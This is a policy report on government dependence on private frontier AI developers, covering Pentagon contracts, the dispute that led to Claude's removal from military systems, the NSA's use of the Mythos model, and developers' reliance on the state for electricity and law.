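# Government Dependence on Private Frontier AI Developers: Control and Responsibility

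## What does it mean for a government to depend on a private AI developer?

A few private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the world, and governments now use those models for defence, intelligence and cyber security. The companies in turn need governments to provide things such as electricity, legal protection and help against theft. This arrangement is unusual for a powerful technology. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that the US government built the first nuclear weapons itself and has never let a private company develop one. With AI, commercial firms developed the most capable models, and the state became their customer.

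### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and can then write text or code, or carry out tasks. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability, and frontier developers are the companies that train them.

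Lawmakers have needed a more precise definition of "frontier". A 2025 California statute, reprinted as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies the term to a general-purpose model if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it, including later adjustments. One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs on the order of 10^15 operations a second and would need about three thousand years to perform that many. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump instead told three agencies to devise a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to a law firm's summary, McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers can work out in advance whether a model will cross California's threshold. The federal threshold is closer to what worries security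 officials, but it depends on a secret test.

Few companies build these models, mainly because computing power costs so much. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, with wide margins of error. At full speed, OpenAI's chips could in principle pass the Californian threshold in under a day, so a single training run is not the main obstacle. Developers also need chips for experiments beforehand and for serving customers afterwards, which took roughly half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025.

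Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of that year alone. The largest developers plan to build far more than their profits could cover, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Universities and public laboratories have mostly stopped competing with companies, which produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index.

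New developers still reach the frontier. The OECD counts eight developers at what it calls the economic frontier (the best models for their price), whereas three years earlier there were two, and it finds that a developer typically stays there for only a few months. A government therefore buys from a small group in which the leader keeps changing. The developers' home countries change much less. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. So Britain and nearly every other state rely on foreign companies that are subject to a foreign government's rules.

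### How a government gets access

The simplest way for a government to use a developer's model is through a cloud service, where officials send requests to a model in a data centre and receive answers. A government can also have a copy of the model placed on its own classified networks, or buy software from a defence contractor that has built a model into its product. US agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, in all three ways. Defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which came out of a dispute that year between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners.

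These routes differ in who can switch the model off. Both sides in the case accepted that Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems ends when it hands over the model. After that, Anthropic cannot alter the model, shut it down, or see what officials ask. Its use restrictions (limits on what a customer may do with a model) bind the Pentagon only by contract.

OpenAI chose a different design for its classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, describes a cloud-only service in which the company runs the safety software and keeps security-cleared staff involved. The company also says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. OpenAI published this account while defending the deal. If the account is accurate, the government would probably lose access to the model if the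 contract were terminated.

In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Tsiporah Fried argues that the ability to suspend access is enough to give a provider strategic leverage. This is true of a cloud service but much less true of a copy on the customer's own network, where the developer's leverage works slowly. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model the way a software firm patches a program; it has to train a replacement. A ministry that quarrels with its supplier can keep using its current copy but won't get the next one. Since developers hold a lead for only a few months, the old copy soon falls behind newer models.

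### Dependence and power

"Dependence" can sound like a complaint. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave it a more exact meaning. A's dependence on B rises with the value A places on goals that B can help it reach, and falls as A finds it easier to reach them elsewhere. Emerson left the exact formula open and fixed only the directions. He then defined B's power over A as the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, and set it equal to A's dependence:

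P(B over A) = D(A on B), and P(A over B) = D(B on A).

On this account, power is a property of a relationship, so it makes no sense to call a company or a ministry powerful without saying over whom.

A defence ministry depends more on an AI supplier when more of its work would suffer without the supplier's model and when it has fewer alternatives. When Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, met Anthropic's leaders in February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and added that his department had "many other vendors to choose from". A buyer who is negotiating has good reason to emphasise its alternatives, and Emerson insisted on also counting the burden of using them. One such burden is vetting, which took 18 months before Anthropic was cleared for top secret work. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) lists the eight companies whose agreements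 for classified networks the Pentagon announced in May 2026: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Only SpaceX, OpenAI and Google are also among the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates. Several of the others mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so the list makes the choice of frontier models look wider than it is.

The ministry is a small customer for its supplier. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. By late 2026, the company was spending on computing at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, about 400 times as much. If the ministry's payments were its only source of influence, it would have very little influence over the supplier.

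A ministry belongs to a state, and the state decides whether a company may export its product, connect a data centre to the grid or sell to other agencies. Emerson intended his concept of dependence to cover most kinds of power, including the power to punish. The developer therefore depends much more on the state than on any one ministry. This matters because the ministry that needs the model does not always control what the developer needs.

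Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power a power advantage, and the average of their dependence the relation's cohesion. If the ministry's dependence on the supplier were 3 out of 10 and the supplier's dependence on the ministry were 1, the supplier would have an advantage of 2, but either side could leave without much harm. If the figures were 9 and 7, the advantage would still be 2, but cohesion would be higher and a break would seriously damage both. Even if the figures were equal, each side would still have the power to hurt the other, and Emerson suggested that the relation itself might then be said to control them both.

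An unequal relation is unstable, in Emerson's view, because the stronger side is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker side then tries to escape. If the supplier is the stronger, there are four ways to restore the balance:

- The ministry can want less from the model, for instance by keeping it out of work that could not survive an interruption.
- It can find other suppliers.
- It can give the supplier more reason to value the relation, through bigger contracts or prestige.
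- It can cut off the supplier's other options. Emerson had in mind the weaker parties joining forces, as workers do in a union; several ministries or allied governments could bargain as one buyer.

He distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its own values so that the other side's demands hurt less. A developer that loosens its usage policy to please a ministry, or a ministry that rewrites its plans around a developer's restrictions, eases the conflict but remains as dependent as before.

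Emerson based his theory mainly on research on small groups, though he meant it to apply to larger ones. A government is also not a single actor. In spring 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products, other parts of the US government were discussing how to use the company's newest model. The theory can still help identify what each side would lose without the other and where else it could turn, but it cannot predict what any particular official will do.

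### Owning, operating and overseeing

People who argue over who should "control" frontier AI often confuse owning, operating and overseeing a model. Owning a model means holding the legal rights to its weights, directly or through the company. Operating it means training, running and maintaining it, and deciding how it behaves from day to day. Overseeing it means checking the operator's work from outside, with or without the power to stop it.

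Different parties can own, operate and oversee an AI system. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes, so even a model's operator seldom owns the hardware it runs on. With Claude Gov, Anthropic owns and trains the model, while the Pentagon and its contractors use it on their own systems. The Pentagon and the cloud providers also test each new version before anyone may use it operationally, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. OpenAI does more of the operating under its agreement, and it says the deployment's design lets it verify for itself that the Pentagon stays within the agreed limits.

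One of the three can change while the others stay the same. A government that bought a frontier developer would own the weights but still need the same engineers to run and improve the model. A regulator with the power to block a release might not know how to repair the fault that worried it. A ministry can run a copy of a model every day without being able to build the next one, and much of its dependence comes from that inability.

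### Three arrangements, and what would make one stable

Under *mutual dependence*, companies own frontier models and do most of the work of running them. The government buys access, oversees them to some degree, and supplies things the companies cannot get elsewhere. This is roughly the American position in late 2026.

Under *state control*, the government has the final decision over a developer's models, whether or not it owns the company. Nationalisation is the extreme form. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that it might be better if building human-level AI "were a government project", as David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reports in Open Forum's *Gods and demons*. A milder version would leave the company in private hands but let officials overrule it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* predicts a similar arrangement, in which states take charge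 of strategic uses without taking ownership.

Or *each side could do without the other*. A government might build its own model or run an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download. A developer might rely on private customers for its revenue and seek no favours from the state. The drawback for an American agency is that the best open-weight model on cyber tasks is six to seven months behind the closed frontier, according to Epoch AI, and comes from a Chinese company, Z.ai.

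In this report, an arrangement is *stable* if its terms survive a serious disagreement, a change of government and a jump in AI capability. The parties may still amend the terms if they use a procedure both have accepted. The terms have failed when one side abandons them or forces new ones on the other.

In a serious disagreement, either side may exploit what the other has already invested in the relationship, a problem economists call hold-up. A new government may also abandon its predecessor's commitments. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes a similar case in export policy, where the Trump administration declined to enforce its predecessor's AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips, and moved to rescind it, though it kept other chip controls. A jump in capability can upset a bargain that neither side wanted to break. When Anthropic announced its Mythos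 model in April 2026, the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws made the company both more useful and more worrying to the state, and no one had written the earlier contracts with such a model in mind.

Stability in this sense differs from Emerson's balance. Balance is one reason to expect terms to last, because neither side gains much by pushing for better ones. But evenly matched parties can still end their relationship when a new model changes what each of them needs.

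A stable arrangement can also be bad for the public. Emerson's equations include the ministry and the supplier but leave out the people whom a model helps to watch or target and the taxpayers who fund it. A government and a few companies could keep a comfortable bargain going for years even if it harmed all these people. Overseers might come to serve the firms they oversee, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Wroe thinks that even an oligopoly in AI would be an unacceptable concentration of power, and that a democratic state has a legitimacy companies lack because it answers to its people. It can answer to them only if they, or at least their legislators, know what it has agreed to. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Warren complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" against misuse of the models it was buying.

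## What do governments rely on frontier developers for, and how hard are they to replace?

Some of that missing information came out in September 2026. The Intercept, an American news site, had sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of which the government had heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes four agreements that involve much more than buying software.

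### What the contracts cover

The Pentagon signed the original four agreements in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI). They were worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to combat and automated decision-making. Dawn reported that the Pentagon's AI office wanted "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps instead of answering one question. These prototypes became the basis of the tools that now run on classified networks.

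The Pentagon also bought advice. Under all four agreements, the companies brief officials on how well their models perform and what later ones may be able to do, comment on the department's plans for adopting AI, and forecast the risks of their own future models so that the military can "avoid strategic surprise". In return, the Pentagon may give them test data and briefings on its missions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. This arrangement also weakens the Pentagon as a buyer, because it needs to know how good its alternatives are and gets part of that knowledge from the sellers.

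A February 27, 2026 amendment lets OpenAI place engineers with military units, including combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations). The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The Google and xAI papers contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified work, so the difference may mean little.

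The Pentagon also wanted models adapted to its needs. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a clause calling for versions with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a request. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the page came from an early draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. Even if it was only a draft, it shows what the department was asking for. A customer that gets a specially adapted model will find it harder to switch to an ordinary one.

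### Targeting, planning and the Maven Smart System

Many military staff use these models for unclassified office tasks. More than 1.3 million defence personnel have used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). More sensitive work takes place on classified networks. Anthropic became the first AI company cleared for these networks in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and for more than a year Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them.

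Claude's best-known military use was in the Maven Smart System, which combines data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web to produce intelligence and suggest targets. Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 with Google as its main partner. Google withdrew the next year after thousands of its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over (Amos Toh and Margaret Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026). Taxpayers paid for Maven's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with US security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion, according to a Reuters report in Military Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

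US forces have used Maven in strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran. During the 2026 Iran campaign, the system produced coordinates for missile strikes and ranked targets by importance, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in Futurism's *Killer Claude*. Claude had been part of Maven since 2024. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of other software, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Both accounts can be true, because a model that summarises intelligence can influence which targets a commander considers without launching anything.

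In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered its commanders to remove Claude within 180 days, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. This suggests the Pentagon thought the company's products might be in use in all three areas, but it doesn't show what Claude did in any of those systems.

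### The NSA's use of Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, is part of the Department of Defense. In April 2026, two months after the department moved to cut Anthropic off, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos, the Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws. At the time, Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access to the model.

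By June, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to adapt Mythos, and the agency was using the model for offensive operations, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. It is unclear whether the engineers took part in the operations. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays the New York Times, reports that the NSA uses Mythos both to test American military networks and to search for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A recently departed senior official compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament".

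People who want to keep a tool have reason to exaggerate its value, but the government also acted as if it needed Mythos when it exempted the NSA's supply from the ban. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, had written in the removal memo that she would consider exemptions only for critical work "where no viable alternative exists". If officials applied that test to the NSA, they concluded that no other company could supply what Mythos did. MeriTalk reported that seventeen former national security officials, in an October court filing, gave Mythos as an example of what the government could lose by excluding Anthropic.

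The American government can also interrupt such work. Parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version of Mythos in June after the White House imposed limits, DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The NSA's British counterparts are in a weaker position. They have said that they get access to Mythos through Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, so they rely on both an American company and the American government's consent.

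### Why the state did not build its own models

The US military once directed its suppliers much more closely. During the Second World War, Toh and Mullins write, government planners allocated scarce materials and set prices and wages. From the late 1970s the government increasingly left development to companies and gave up much of its ability to build weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Officials expected competition to deliver new technology faster and more cheaply. By the time large language models became useful, the government was already used to buying technology from companies.

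The US government could probably afford the computing power. A year of computing at Anthropic's late-2026 rate would cost about 4% of the Pentagon's budget, which The Intercept puts at nearly a trillion dollars. But a public laboratory would have to compete for chips and data centres with companies that are already buying them, and it would need people who know how to use them.

Governments may find it harder to hire skilled researchers than to find the money. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a nationalised Chinese laboratory could fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing, if it lost its best researchers or had to answer to a slow bureaucracy. Chinese policy documents stress pay reform, attracting talent and letting researchers move between companies and institutes. Beijing has far more power over companies than Washington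 does, so if it worries about driving researchers away, an American agency limited to civil-service pay should worry too.

Frontier developers are also hard to replace because a frontier model can fall behind within months. The Pentagon still flies aircraft designed in the 1950s, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is reasonable for bombers, but a government laboratory that built one excellent model and then waited for its next budget would soon have an outdated model.

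Buying lets the state avoid most of these costs. The Pentagon pays Anthropic little, which gives it little influence over the company but also makes the purchase a bargain, since investors and other customers fund nearly all of Anthropic's computing. Commercial supply can also be fast. A Pentagon official said in August that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to Vanguardia's *EU busca el dominio de la IA militar*, a Spanish version of the same New York Times report.

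Toh and Mullins accept that buying commercial technology can save money when officials do it well, but they object that the military mostly rents its AI, which leaves it with only a limited ability to control or oversee the models, algorithms and data that guide decisions about whom to attack. They want the government to rebuild its own capacity to develop and maintain key parts of the system, especially the data, and to accept the initial expense and inefficiency.

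The Pentagon's own tests of new Claude versions show how a model performs on the cases testers thought of, but reveal little about how training shaped it. Owning the weights would help only partly, since even developers cannot fully explain why their models produce a given answer. The argument about data and platforms is stronger, because a government could learn to run those itself without training a frontier model.

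The history of outsourcing fits some parts of the AI market better than others. After the Cold War, defence companies merged, competition faded and costs did not fall. In frontier models, by contrast, competition has so far grown, with more developers at the economic frontier than three years ago. Maven looks much more like the older defence market, because a single company owns the platform and the military has built its working habits around it.

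### Replacing one model with another

Most of the work of replacing a model comes before and after the new one is installed. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models", and the change itself can take minutes.

First, officials have to approve the new model for the network. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. The official who cited four days for Gemini was probably describing a different job. Google already had an agreement with the department, and a new version from a known supplier should need less checking than a new supplier's first model.

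Engineers then have to reconnect everything that relied on the old model. Maven contained many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir had to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

The rebuilt system needs testing again, because each model makes its own kinds of mistakes. One contractor complained to Reuters that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An analyst may notice this inconsistency in a chat window, but it is much easier to miss when an automated workflow passes the answer straight to the next step.

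Finally, staff have to learn the new model's weaknesses. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), worries that this bias may get slightly worse during a switch. People who spent months learning where Claude goes wrong will keep looking for those errors while its replacement makes different ones. The most skilled users are the most exposed because they built the most elaborate workflows.

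Some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the change, in one technologist's words, and the chief information officer of a federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. Others complied and went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. Such delays also make a developer harder to replace, even though they have nothing to do with how the software works.

### How far the military had got by November 2026

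In February a defence official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because rival companies "are just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). But on March 20 a Marine Corps colonel said the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

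In June the department was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements across its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). The 180 days ran out in early September. On September 10 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By early October a spokesperson had said that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

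The move took about seven months, longer than the order allowed but much shorter than Saunders's estimate. One likely reason for the speed is that the Pentagon had signed with Anthropic's three main rivals in July 2025, so it could extend existing prototypes when talks with Anthropic failed.

Military contractors had made less progress in removing Claude. In mid-July the Air Force told many of its largest suppliers to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by September 1. About a month later it told them to wait. The Pentagon could therefore finish removing Claude from its own systems while companies that build its weapons still had it in theirs.

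Michael's most recent description was also narrower than the October statement. When CNBC asked him on November 20 whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and added supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer doesn't rule out use by the NSA. In May he had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle.

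It is harder to tell whether the replacements are as good. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, but he had led the failed negotiations and was defending the result. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute, but the reports they cite on its struggle to remove Claude date from March, before most of that work was done.

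One official who spoke to Vincent pays for Claude at home and gets done there in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's setup, because GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email. The time difference is therefore weak evidence that Claude is better, and the military has some problems that no supplier can fix.

### One supplier or a whole industry

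Michael said relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the merits of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind. Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, is building systems that can switch between models from any vendor. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, told Axios that the infrastructure should work even if operators wanted to use an open-source Chinese model.

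Switching suppliers works well when several companies sell models of similar quality, as it turned out they did when Claude had to be replaced in Maven. The NSA judged that Mythos had no equally good substitute in the spring of 2026, and being able to switch is of little use without one. A company's lead may last only months, but an intelligence agency may not want to wait that long.

Having several suppliers also doesn't reduce dependence on the industry as a whole. The Pentagon still needs somebody to train the next model, and if every developer raised its prices or refused the same use, switching between them would not help. OpenAI says its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, which is close to what Anthropic asked for, but The Intercept argues that the contract allows any use the government considers lawful. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon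 went to great trouble to replace one supplier with another that has similar limits.

Employees at rival companies may push their employers towards the same limits. Google left Project Maven because its employees objected, and OpenAI added protections against surveillance to its 2026 deal after a backlash from employees and the public. A ministry can make companies compete on price, but that will not help much if their researchers object to the same work.

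## What do developers need from the state in energy and law?

Developers depend on governments too, most visibly for electricity. A new AI data centre can draw a gigawatt, enough to power about 750,000 homes by a common industry estimate (WTOP News, *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data center*, 2026). Building and powering one requires permission from several public bodies. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing, so the applicant is often a landlord or a power company, but the developer still has to wait for approval.

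Developers also want changes to the law, including a single national rulebook for AI and protection from lawsuits. President Trump has been friendly to the industry on much of this, but he controls less than his announcements suggest. States and cities make many decisions about electricity, and Congress and the courts make most decisions about law.

### Getting a gigawatt

A company first needs land, and in most places a city or county decides what it may build there. More than 30 local governments in North Carolina have halted new data centres since February 2026, for several months to a year, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*. In November the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to keep refusing applications until the end of June 2027. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports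 that voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres by November 4, favouring tighter control in 46.

A governor can stop projects statewide. New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for data centres drawing more than 20 megawatts, but Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed a narrower order in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Until July 2027, the state's largest AI projects must pass an environmental and economic review before getting permits. Developers have sued over some pauses elsewhere, and several local governments have since withdrawn or replaced theirs. Even so, opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, according to EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*.

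The company also has to ask the local utility for a connection. The utility and the regional grid operator, which balances supply and demand, study whether existing lines and power plants can serve the new customer. In Northern Virginia the wait grew from two years to as much as seven, and Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

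The business news site Quartz reports that a large data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the transmission lines that supply it with power take five to ten years. Large transformers take about two and a half years to arrive. Officials can shorten permitting, but they can't do much about a shortage of transformers.

Some companies are building their own power plants so that their data centres can start before the grid is ready. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) counts 59 data centres that plan to do this, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. Cleanview found that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have signed leases for more than 10 gigawatts of such power. But a gas plant needs an air permit from the state and possibly from the federal government, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Gas turbines are also scarce,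 with waits of up to seven years, so some data centres have turned to refurbished jet engines.

A company that leaves the grid to avoid one regulator therefore has to deal with another, and sometimes with angry neighbours. In Memphis, xAI trucked in mobile gas generators to get its data centre running sooner. The city now has a pause on data centres, and its draft law lists backup generators among the burdens that data centres may bring.

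### Federal help and its limits

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an order to speed up data centre construction. It covers data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, those with at least $500 million of committed investment, and others that certain cabinet secretaries designate. The order directs agencies to look for kinds of construction they can exempt from full environmental review and opens federal land to developers.

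It also directs the Commerce Department to arrange financial support. Federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost would normally not count as enough federal control to require an environmental review, so a project could receive a lot of public money without a review.

Trump's order binds federal agencies but not county planning boards or state utility commissions. A later president could also easily revoke it, just as it revoked an order on AI infrastructure that the Biden administration had issued six months earlier.

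Federal land is a useful but limited form of this help. The Energy Department picked the investment firm Brookfield to develop a $100 billion data centre at Paducah, Kentucky, where the government once enriched uranium. Brookfield will lease the land, but the energy company NextEra will build the power supply, according to POWER Magazine's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*.

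The campus needs 1.8 gigawatts of power, and the partners advertise 4.6 gigawatts of dedicated generation. Only 2 gigawatts of the advertised total is generation, all of it from gas. The rest is batteries, which store electricity but don't produce it. The campus should be complete in 2031 or 2032. Although it is on federal land, Kentucky's utility regulators must approve the power supply agreement.

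The government has similar plans elsewhere. A 10-gigawatt data centre in Ohio would run on 9.2 gigawatts of new gas plants, according to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, has chosen a contractor for a 1-gigawatt data centre at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. But it has so far agreed only to negotiate, and has not awarded a lease (NNSA, 2026).

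Some of the rules for connecting to the grid come from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency that regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to consider new rules for customers drawing more than 20 megawatts, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules*. In December FERC told PJM, the country's largest grid operator, to offer new kinds of service to data centres beside power plants.

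Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) explains how one of these would work. Suppose a data centre needs 1,000 megawatts and the plant next door supplies 900. The data centre could buy just 100 megawatts of guaranteed service from the grid, and PJM would plan lines and capacity only for that 100. In exchange, the data centre would have to install equipment that stops it from drawing more.

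On June 18, 2026, FERC gave PJM and five other grid operators 60 days to defend their rules for large customers or propose new ones. The orders did not change any rules (law firm Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). They did less than the administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026). FERC left the states in charge of where power plants go and what retail customers pay. Energy analysts told Bloomberg Law that this caution protects FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the reach of its authority (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026).

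In October FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power at times to large customers that lacked matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM has since proposed to study new data centres and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). This would help if FERC approves it and PJM keeps to the timetable, but any transmission lines needed would still have to be built.

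PJM also expects to be short of power. An auction in July 2026 to secure supply for 2028 and 2029 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM thinks it needs, so PJM proposed a one-time purchase of up to that amount. According to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*, FERC accepted the basic design in September but suspended the purchase until February 2027, partly because it was not satisfied with how PJM would divide the cost. At the proposed price cap of $555 per megawatt per day, the full purchase would cost about $1.4 billion a year. The governors of all 13 states in PJM's area want to steer the cost towards data centres that have neither brought their own supply nor agreed to cut their use when power is short.

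By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts so much that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase might shrink to 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Governments should be careful about granting favours based on a forecast that can change this much in a few months.

### What governments expect companies to pay for

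Elected officials want new data centres without higher household bills, so they have asked the companies to pay for the electricity supply. Trump announced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026 (T&D World, *FERC Targets June 2026 Action on Large Load Interconnection Proceeding*). Executives at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI agreed to cover the cost of power plants and grid upgrades, according to *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*. The Energy Department sought proposals for the Paducah site funded entirely by the applicants. A SoftBank group company has committed $4.2 billion to new transmission lines at the Ohio site.

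The government also relies on companies for computing power in public science. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research. It now involves more than 15 agencies and over $5 billion in federal money, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) reported more than $800 million in commitments from outside partners, including computing, access to models and some direct funding.

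On October 8, eleven companies pledged another $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. AMP and Emerald AI pledged $100 million each, and Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe and Micron pledged $50 million each. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD account for more than 60% of the total, and the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for about a fifth.

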